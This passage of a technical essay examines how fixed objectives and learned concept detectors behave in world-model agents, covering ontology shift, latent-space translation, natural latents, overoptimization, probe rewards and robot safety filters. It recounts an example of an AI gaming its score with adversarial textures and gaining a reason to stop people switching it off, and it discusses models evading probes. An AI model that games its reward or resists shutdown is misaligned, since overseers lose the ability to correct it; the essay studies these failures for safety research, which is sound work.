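The objective can never distinguish between things that the encoder didn't distinguish when it was frozen. Suppose the kitchen robot goes to work for a diabetic whose insulin pump has a small light that is green when the pump works and amber when it is blocked. An encoder trained in kitchens may discard the light as irrelevant. The robot then can't learn what an amber light means or come to treat it as bad.

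A less drastic version gives the objective its own frozen encoder and lets the rest of the agent keep learning. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes sketches LeCun's social drives this way, with a frozen video classifier inside the cost module. The robot's world model could then learn that an amber light leads to a collapse. If the frozen classifier recognises a collapse, the planner will use the light to avoid one. The agent can therefore use new knowledge to pursue its original objective, but the cost module does not penalise harms that the frozen encoder never detects.

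Labels are also easier to produce if the classifier reads video. Byrnes points out that if it read latent states, the labels would have to reflect how the AI was thinking about a scene. For example, a person may be physically comfortable but distressed, and the right label would depend on which aspect the latent state represented.

Planning is harder, because the frozen encoder takes images and the planner imagines latent states. A trained decoder has to turn each imagined state *ŝ* into a picture first:

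$$C(\hat s) = U\big(E_0(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat s))\big)$$

Real camera images give the decoder a fixed target, so retraining can't change its output format unnoticed. But the agent has to generate an image for every step of every plan it considers, and each image shows only what a camera would see, so a toddler hidden behind the counter doesn't affect the plan's score.

### Slowing the world model down

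Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the same critique, replied to Byrnes's question about the immutable cost that immutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" module still changes when engineers release a new version, and they could slow the world model's learning so that its upper levels, which hold the most abstract concepts, stay practically fixed within a version. The critic, the interpretability tools and the people overseeing the system would then have time to catch up. Leventov suggested that these levels should not change much over any five-year period, because the public also needs time to adjust to a new kind of mind.

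At each release, engineers would refit the objective to the new encoder. One way is to run stored recordings *x*ᵢ through both versions and choose the new objective that best reproduces the old scores:

$$U_{n+1} = \arg\min_{U} \sum_i \big[\, U(\mathrm{Enc}_{n+1}(x_i)) - U_n(\mathrm{Enc}_n(x_i)) \,\big]^2$$

Periodic retraining gives the module that scores plans new weights in each version, so only the fitting procedure and the recordings stay the same. Errors can also build up. If each refit misjudges a fresh 1 per cent of cases, the tenth successor agrees with the original on about 90 per cent of cases and the fiftieth on about 61 per cent. Engineers can avoid this by fitting every version to the original human labels, but those labels cover only the situations that people had thought of at the start.

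Nobody has run an agent on Leventov's timetable. Duan's experiments with language models suggest that refitting the probes is practical, since new probes recovered nearly all of what the frozen ones had lost. The larger drawback is that the agent would be less useful, because it could store new facts in memory, such as where the new tenant keeps the pans, but couldn't form a new abstract category until the next release.

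### Correcting the read-out against a sensor

An engineer who wants the model to learn quickly can keep retraining the read-out on sensor readings, as Byrnes's steering subsystem does with its thought assessors. Engineers can also use the same readings the other way round. They freeze the read-out *r* and add a penalty to the world model's training whenever *r* disagrees with the sensor reading *y*:

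$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \mu\,\big[\, r(\mathrm{Enc}_\theta(x)) - y \,\big]^2$$

This keeps the concept fixed, so the objective can stay unchanged. It also uses some of the model's capacity, because part of the latent state is reserved for concepts the engineers chose.

Both methods depend on how often the sensor has something to report. Suppose the direction that represents a concept turns by δ degrees between corrections, and each correction removes a fraction *k* of the accumulated error. Just before each correction, the error settles at

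$$g = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

If the direction turns by 0.1 degrees a day and *k* is one half, a heat read-out that the robot's thermometer corrects daily is never more than 0.2 degrees off the true direction. A read-out that learns from screams, in a home with one scream a year, is 73 degrees off just before the next scream. In the earlier two-entry kitchen example, an error of 45 degrees was enough to make the robot put the hot pan on the floor.

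Many concepts, such as pain, dishonesty and contentment, have no sensor that measures them. People can instead label videos for these concepts second by second, and engineers can keep training the read-out on those labels. But people miss things, and old videos can't show whether the read-out is right about a plan that nobody has tried. As the agent learns about situations the videos don't cover, the read-out may keep matching the labels on familiar scenes while its outputs on new ones go unchecked.

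### Translating new states into old ones

Instead of retraining the objective, engineers can put a translator in front of it. They run the same recordings through the old and new encoders and fit a map from the new states to the old ones, usually a matrix *M* and an offset *b*:

$$s_{\text{old}} \approx M s_{\text{new}} + b, \qquad C = U(M s_{\text{new}} + b)$$

Fitting the map requires no labels for pain or anything else. If the space has rotated, the map rotates it back. Because both encoders receive identical recordings, the fitting has more information to use than de Blanc's method, which matched states by the structure of the two models.

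Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues tested such maps on game-playing agents in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025). They joined one agent's encoder to another agent's controller, the part that picks actions, with no further training. In a car-racing game, the joined agents averaged between −49 and 351 points without a map and between 626 and 859 with one, about as good as agents whose parts were trained together. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the joined agents did much worse than ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that a slight misalignment is enough to cause a crash in that game.

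Maps can also carry a concept between language models from different companies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. If the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85 per cent would have an AUC of 0.84. Directions for steering a model towards a concept usually lost more when transferred. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that transferred steering directions work, but that directions computed in the model itself are usually better. A fixed objective only needs to read concepts from the model, so the probe results are the relevant ones. Successive versions of one agent should also be easier to match than models from different companies.

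A map may fail on unfamiliar material without obvious warning. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained translators between text encoders without paired examples. They required that a vector translated there and back return to the original, and that translated vectors be indistinguishable from real ones. One translator, trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the correct vectors (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), and the right text was the closest match 84 per cent of the time. On medical records the similarity was 0.82, but the right record was the closest match only 1 per cent of the time. Some other pairs of encoders did far better on the same records. An engineer who checked only average similarity before moving a robot from a kitchen to a hospital could miss such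 a failure.

Ontology shifts cause a different failure. When the old pain entry has split into injury and distress, as in the hospital example, every weighting of the two fits the stored recordings equally well. Ridge regression, a standard fitting method that keeps weights small, will set both to about 0.5. The objective then gives an anaesthetised patient in surgery half the penalty of full pain, although nobody chose that value.

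### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is certain to be recoverable from another. Their theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Here the agents can be the robot's old and new models. Each model's hidden variable must satisfy *mediation*: once its value is known, *X*₁ tells nothing more about *X*₂. The old concept Λ must also satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that either part alone is enough to determine it:

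$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here *H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The soup's temperature is nearly a natural latent, because a thermometer in either half of the pan can measure it and, once it is known, the motion of molecules in one half gives almost no information about the motion in the other.

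The theorem states that the old concept is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's variables if and only if it is a natural latent. For "if", the new model's variable explains the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes the old concept, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine it. For "only if", the new model might use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its hidden variable, so the old concept is guaranteed to be a function of that variable only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine it.

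Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, so the theorem has an approximate form. If mediation in the new model fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy in the old one by at most ε_red, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{old}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{new}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias that someone flips in two batches of 1,000. Either batch alone nearly always shows whether heads or tails is in the majority, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Any new model that explains the link between the batches must therefore determine the majority with no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

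The guarantee is weaker for pain. Let *X*₁ be a patient's face and *X*₂ the patient's voice, and suppose each leaves a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about whether the patient is in pain. That is 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so even with perfect mediation the bound is 0.94 bits. A yes-or-no variable has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bound rules out almost nothing. A translation may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

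The guarantee also assumes that the old and new models make equal predictions, but an agent learns in order to predict better, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. It establishes that a translation exists without supplying it, so somebody still has to find the right variables in the new network. The theory is unfinished. An update to the web version of *Natural Latents* withdrew a proof that would have extended the result to a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent. Wentworth (2025) adds in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that the theory shows which information a model must pass around but much less about how the model will represent it. A commenter there objects that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. If so, the theory works better for concepts like temperature than for much of what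 people would want an objective to protect.

### Whether networks converge

Translation would be easier if networks that learn about the same world tended to develop similar representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They had found that more capable models represented the same inputs in more similar ways, even when one model had learned from images and the other from text.

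Part of that trend came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that wide networks can look similar even when they are unrelated, and that searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further. When they shuffled the inputs to estimate the score expected by chance and counted only the excess, the convergence in overall similarity largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which inputs were near neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

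*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between models extends beyond neighbours. The researchers linked all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of connections, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that more capable models shared more of these connections. When they also required the lengths of the shared connections to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

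Two models may both represent a grimacing patient as more similar to a crying child than to a sleeping one, which helps in finding the right region of the new latent space for a fixed objective. But distances differ most between models, and they matter for the size of a cost and the threshold of a guardrail.

It is also uncertain which features converge. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks constrain the computation a network can use, and cites experiments in which harder tasks made networks' learned dynamics more alike even as their weights grew more different. If that holds generally, capable world models should share the concepts that prediction requires. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that networks may instead agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate their representations whether or not they matter most. In that case, two models could match closely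 on walls and furniture and still differ on which people are suffering.

Good performance doesn't show that networks have similar representations. Groups of networks can perform equally well even if representations are more alike in some groups than in others, according to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026). Similarity can also vary within one computation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the CKA similarity between language models' representations was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. Concepts that describe the input may therefore carry over better than concepts that depend on what the model has concluded, such as whether a speaker is lying.

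### Writing the specification over an audited model

Engineers could also define the objective on a second world model that people can read, instead of on learned latent states. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a framework with a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. The AI can be an opaque network whose latent space keeps changing, because the specification refers only to variables that people have defined and inspected. When science or experience forces a change in those variables, people have to rewrite the specification, so an ontology shift can't go unnoticed.

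The guarantee is relative to the model. If the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million when the model is right, and the model is wrong in one situation in a thousand, the real limit is

$$P(\text{harm}) \le 10^{-6} + 10^{-3} \approx 0.001$$

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model, and a better proof would not reduce it. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to prove much about things like human bodies. Supporters of the approach answer that a model can include wide margins of uncertainty, so that the proof covers every world within them. This is plausible for an electricity grid or a chemical plant, but in a kitchen, margins wide enough to cover anything a toddler might do could leave the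 robot with no provably safe way to move the soup.

The robot must also identify its current state in the audited model, and it still relies on a trained network to detect whether the heap under the blanket is a person. The proposal therefore solves the problem of shifting coordinates in planning but not in perception.

### Acting cautiously when readings disagree

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, introduced the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts and values defined in one model become ambiguous in a better one. He calls the task of carrying them over to the new model *concept extrapolation*. In his approach, the old objective may have several reasonable successors, and the agent behaves conservatively until it learns which one people want.

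One simple rule is to keep every reading that fits the old cases and choose the plan whose worst score is least bad. The hospital robot might face these costs:

| Plan | If "pain" meant injury | If "pain" meant distress | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the patient for surgery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancel the surgery | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait and ask a nurse | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

The robot waits and asks. If the nurse explains that surgery under anaesthetic is acceptable, the robot can stop treating such cases as injury and prepare the patient.

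The agent first has to produce the alternative readings. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, describes a way to do this for classifiers. Several output networks are trained to fit the same labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A few more labels then show which network to keep. The method works when the new setting contains cases where the readings differ, such as a patient under anaesthetic. Researchers have mostly tested it on image and text classification, which is much simpler than choosing between meanings of harm.

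Leventov suggests a different trigger for caution in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. A monitor would record how much the social and self-serving cost terms normally contribute in each kind of situation. If the situation was new, or self-serving terms influenced a plan more than usual, the agent would plan again at a more abstract level or reconfigure its actor. He acknowledges that the monitor could fail and that the agent could tamper with it.

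Judging each plan by its worst case across possible readings of the objective becomes less practical as ambiguities multiply. Ten independent yes-or-no ambiguities give 1,024 readings, and adding a reading can never improve a plan's worst case. An agent that learns quickly might spend much of its time asking questions, some of which people couldn't answer. Waiting isn't always safe either, for instance when a robot is already holding boiling soup. The rule also protects only against disagreements among the readings the agent has considered. If all of them treat a heap under a blanket as laundry, the robot will keep walking even if the heap is something else.

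## What planning does to learned concept detectors inside the objective

A detector can fail even if its inputs never drift, because a planner chooses which situations the detector scores. The planner searches for high scores, and some of the highest come from the detector's mistakes.

### Why the objective needs trained parts

Nobody can list all the exceptions that a hand-written rule for "a person is in pain" would need. A rule based on open mouths, shut eyes and loud noises, for example, would go off whenever somebody sang and miss a man lying quietly with a broken hip. But people can label examples of pain without defining it, so a builder would train a classifier on their labels, freeze its weights and place it inside the objective module. The module then never changes, as LeCun requires, but the builder loses some of the benefit of a short, inspectable objective because nobody can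 read the classifier like code.

The video classifier that Byrnes sketches for LeCun's social drives in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is of this kind. He calls it the Prosociality Score Model. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on the five social terms, and a weighted sum turns the ratings into one score:

$$P = w_1\,\text{interaction} + w_2\,\text{joy} + w_3\,\text{company} + w_4\,\text{praise} - w_5\,\text{pain}$$

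The network learns to predict *P*, and a high prediction lowers the intrinsic cost.

Suppose all five weights are 1. An ordinary family dinner might score 6, 6, 10 and 2 on the pleasant questions and 1 on pain, which is subtracted, for a total of 23. Byrnes's heroin-drip scene scores four tens and a zero, for a total of 40. A more accurate network would still return 40, because the labels leave out what is wrong with the scene.

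In Byrnes's other example, the network makes a mistake. An AI with this objective finds that films of happy people raise its score even when no happy people are present, so it starts making its own. While adjusting settings in the editing software, it discovers that certain textures raise the score far higher than any real scene does, and it plays the textured film on a loop. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*, meaning one adjusted until a network gives a badly wrong answer. Here the AI made the adjustments itself. The film seems harmless, but once the AI works out that people might switch it off, it has a reason to stop them.

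Freezing the classifier prevents the AI from retraining it to return high scores, but it also lets the textures keep fooling it. The builder could add the film to the training data and install a new version. Byrnes doubts that such patches would be enough, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on strange inputs that an opponent has chosen. After each patch, the planner would search for the next input that works.

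In the comments, one reader suggested starting from a network that had already learned to predict video and training a small classifier of human feelings on top. Byrnes answered that he had assumed builders would do this anyway, since it is standard practice. He agreed that a classifier using latent states instead of pixels might make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar scenes, but saw no reason the problem would disappear.

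### How search selects for errors

A simple model shows how much damage ordinary errors do. Each plan has a true value *V*, and the detector adds an error *X*, so the planner sees only the score

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose that a plan's true value *V* and the error *X* in its score are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the two vary equally, on average half of any high score *V* + *X* is true value and half is error. The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of about 2.3.

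| Plans searched | Best score | True value of that plan | Value with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search finds better plans in this model, but the planner's overestimate grows from 2.3 to 3.4, even though the detector's average error over all plans is zero. The overestimate matters most for guardrails, which depend on absolute scores. A rule meant to admit only plans worth at least 4 would admit the highest-scoring of the 1,000 plans, which is worth 2.3.

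A noisier detector wastes more of the search. If the errors have standard deviation σ and *m* is the average best of *n* standard normal draws, the chosen plan has

$$\text{score} = m\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{true value} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 3, the best of 1,000 plans scores about 10.2 and is worth only 1.0.

### When a few errors are enormous

Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. The textured film causes a different kind of error, which is rare but far bigger than any real difference between plans. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

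Suppose true values still follow the bell curve, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*². Then one plan in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically about 38, while the largest true value is about 3.2, so the planner nearly always picks the plan with the largest error. Since the errors are independent of true value, that plan is hardly better than one picked at random.

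| Plans searched | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching a thousand times as many plans makes the result worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They take all plans whose score exceeds a threshold *t* and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of true value, slightly more than heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then

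$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid X + V \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Picking the highest-scoring plans then gains nothing over picking plans at random. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A companion theorem covers errors whose tail falls off very fast, as a normal distribution's does. If such errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

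Independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues describe a detector that makes no errors on very good or very bad plans, but has normal errors with variance 4 on middling ones, where *V* lies between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero for every true value. Yet a high score now nearly always belongs to a middling plan with a lucky error, because errors of that size are commoner than excellent plans. However far the planner searches, the expected true value approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the lucky errors favour plans at the top of the middling range.)

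Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case, because it rules out enormous errors. Byrnes's five ratings are each already capped at 10. The film could then at best tie with a room full of happy people, but it takes less effort, so the planner could still choose it. Caps can also distort the goal itself. In the paper's example, a stock-trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell below the cap.

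### Measurements of overoptimization

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimises a learned score too hard. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its ratings of a language model's answers, then optimised the answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model rated the results.

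They measured the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system's answers and the original system's. One method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

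The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Further search lowers the gold score, and at *d* = 5 the gain is gone. The proxy's score keeps rising, so an engineer who watched only that score would not notice the decline. Search lowered the gold score less when the proxy was larger.

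Independent normal errors can't produce this downturn, because with them true value rises in a straight line with *d*, as if β were zero. Heavy-tailed errors could produce it, so Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The ratings of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normal, though the 7-billion-parameter model's ratings of random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for inputs that would get extreme ratings. The best one they found was so unlikely that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising average reward by about 0.02.

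They conclude that the errors in these models are probably light-tailed but not independent of true value. For example, optimising for a false high score may favour features of an answer that people dislike. They could not rule out that a better search would find larger errors, and they expect some future rewards to have heavy tails, since many real-world quantities do. A household objective that includes several frozen classifiers, each covering thousands of kinds of scene, has more places where a huge error could occur than a model that rates chat answers.

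### Probes as rewards

A concept detector that reads latent states does the same job as an interpretability probe, so experiments that use probes as rewards are directly relevant to LeCun's design. Training against a probe is risky because a network can learn to change its internal states so that the probe no longer detects the concept, without changing its behaviour.

The risk depends on which parts the optimisation can change. Gradient training that reaches the encoder can alter the representation, as in the earlier example of the robot arm whose reported temperature fell while the arm stayed hot. A planner with frozen networks can only search for situations that the detector already gets wrong. Builders who use a probe as a reward can get some of the same protection by running it on a frozen copy of the network.

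Probe rewards can work under moderate optimisation. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes that detect false claims to train a version of Google's Gemma 3 to correct itself. They reported that the trained model, running together with the probes, was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original. This is a good result, but it covers one concept in a chat model that training changed only to a limited extent, which is a much easier test than a planner that searches a million imagined futures.

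### Failure detectors on robots

Roboticists have built something close to a fixed detector on a learned world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) call it a *latent safety filter* in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It checks each action another controller proposes and takes over if the action looks dangerous.

People first label images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failures a negative number. Spilled sweets on a table are easy to recognise once they are there. But a robot has to stop earlier, while it can still prevent the spill. The filter therefore computes a safety margin *M* for every latent state *z*:

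$$M(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[M(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here *z*′ is the state that the world model predicts after action *a*, and *M* is the lowest safety margin along the safest available route. If *M* is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. In practice, a trained network estimates *M* from experience simulated in the frozen world model. If the predicted margin after a proposed action is too low, a fallback policy chooses the action instead, aiming to keep *M* as high as possible.

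In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one recorded failure, *M* turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fall until step 28, when they were lying flat. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent and raised safe successes from 64 to 80 per cent. Another filter, which estimated the risk of failure instead, reduced failures to 22 per cent only by leaving 70 per cent of the trials unfinished.

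The team then had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements and 150 showed deliberate spills. A controller that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled sweets in about 73 per cent of runs, and the filter cut this to about 26 per cent. Three of the four failures that remained with the filter involved a single sweet. A careful controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter.

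The filter still worked with bags of other Skittles flavours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the world model could not predict how they would move. If so, the detector could have identified a spill, and the robot failed because the world model never predicted one. The researchers also acknowledge that the world model needs some unsafe data to learn from. Such data is easy to collect with sweets, but not when the failure would injure someone, such as a toddler being scalded.

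A filter differs from a term in the objective because the main controller usually proposes actions without consulting it, so the controller doesn't search for the filter's mistakes. The fallback policy does search for them, because it picks the action with the highest predicted margin. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the resulting failure. Its world model had never seen a simulated car enter a certain danger zone. The model predicted that a car driving in would jump instantly to a safe spot on the other side, so the filter treated driving into the zone as an escape route.

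Owners will also want to add new rules. Nakamura and colleagues have to recompute *M* for every new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes the rule from a user's picture instead. The filter treats latent states similar enough to the picture as failures, so it needs no retraining for each rule. A picture of spilled soup is easier to supply than a labelled data set. But similarity still depends on the encoder, so the filter may not match a picture of harm to one person with harm to another.

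### Filters that refuse too much

A builder can use *conformal calibration*, a standard technique, to set a filter's threshold so that it misses few dangers. The builder takes dangerous actions that were not used in training and ranks them by the filter's danger score. With 99 such actions and a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the builder sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new dangerous action of the same kind then has at most a 5 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

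The words "of the same kind" are important. Suppose a planner has 100 dangerous plans to try, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the detector. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A planner that searches for high scores under a calibrated detector will therefore probably find a danger the detector misses. The guarantee is much better suited to a detector that filters plans outside the search than to one used as a term inside it.

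Calibration also says nothing about how many safe actions the filter will refuse. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trace many refusals to the encoder. If it gives a safe and a dangerous situation the same latent state, a filter has to refuse both to block the dangerous one. To measure this, they sort recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and similar movements. If cell *j* holds *a*ⱼ safe actions and *b*ⱼ dangerous ones, the *overlap* is the share of safe actions that have a dangerous one in their cell:

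$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the kitchen robot's records contain 1,000 safe movements, and 200 of them share a cell with a movement that hurt somebody, an overlap of 20 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse at least those 200 safe movements to block every recorded injury. A trained classifier can often do better, because it can make different decisions within a cell.

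Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three ways of using the safety labels: to train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, to train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder that learns only from the labels. In a simulated navigation task, with the same calibration target for all three, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This supports giving the objective its own encoder rather than having it share the planner's. The extra encoder can recover details that the world model discards, but not details that the camera never recorded, such as a child under a blanket.

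### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Averaging the scores of several detectors can reduce error. If four detectors have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the error of their average has variance ¼. In the normal model, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is then worth about 2.9, up from 2.3 with one detector. But detectors trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, four detectors raise the value only to about 2.5, and an unlimited number would raise it to about 2.6.

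A more cautious rule uses the lowest of the detectors' scores, so a plan scores well only if every detector scores it highly. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested conservative rules like this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up like Gao's. For best-of-*n*, the rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved the final gold score by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, combining them with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without reducing performance. However, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not end it, because all the members sometimes made the same error. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in their final training. Four networks trained only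 on uncovered children are therefore little better than one at detecting the toddler under the blanket.

Pessimism can increase failures when it isn't based on good information about where the errors are. Seo and colleagues adapted two methods from reinforcement learning that lower the estimated value of actions outside the training data. On a task where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack, the two methods had failure rates of 33 and 41 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the plain safety filter, which had no such pessimism.

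### Limiting the search

Builders can also make the planner search less. If errors are normally distributed, stopping at 1,000 plans instead of a million lowers the true value from 3.4 to 2.3. If errors are heavy-tailed, the smaller search is better. Gao's curves have a best stopping point, but engineers need the gold score to find it, and there is no gold model for human welfare.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a softer limit. The agent ranks plans from some trusted source, such as imitations of human behaviour, and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. Any harm is then at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted source. If one in a million plans from that source would cause a disaster, an agent with *q* at 1 per cent has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it. In the normal model, a random plan from the top 1 per cent is worth about 1.9, not much less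 than the best of 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example it is worth only about 0.2, so the limit reduces the danger, but the detector is still not much use for choosing plans.

The bound applies to each choice, so a robot that makes 10,000 choices could still reach the disaster. The robot also needs a trusted source of plans that seldom causes harm.

### Penalising the unfamiliar

Since detectors and world models are least reliable far from their training data, an objective can penalise plans that go there. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement, *u*, as a sign that the main world model was guessing. They then counted high disagreement as a failure in its own right:

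$$\tilde\ell(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

The threshold ε comes from calibration on familiar data, and κ sets the scale. Any imagined step with *u* above ε gets a negative number, however safe the predicted scene looks. On the block-pulling task, over 1,000 random starting positions, the results were:

| Protection | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
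| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with the penalty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Filter with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The penalty prevented a third of the plain filter's failures, but one trial in five still failed. It also made the filter intervene about five times as often. The cruder measure counted ordinary randomness as ignorance, so more than a quarter of the trials went unfinished, though the failure rate was slightly lower.

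The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a driving simulation whose training data contained no dangerous states, the calibrated filter correctly classified 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. When the researchers raised ε by 0.3, it recognised only 43 per cent of the unsafe states. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model can be wrong even in situations like those it was trained on.

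Language-model developers often use a different penalty, the KL divergence from the system's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that it gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, errors above *x* have probability 1/*x*². If an agent there behaves normally except on one occasion in 100,000, when it chooses an action with an error above a million, its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. Raising the average true value by 10 would require a divergence of 50. A penalty on average behaviour barely increases when an exploit is rare and extreme, whereas a limit on each imagined step could catch it.

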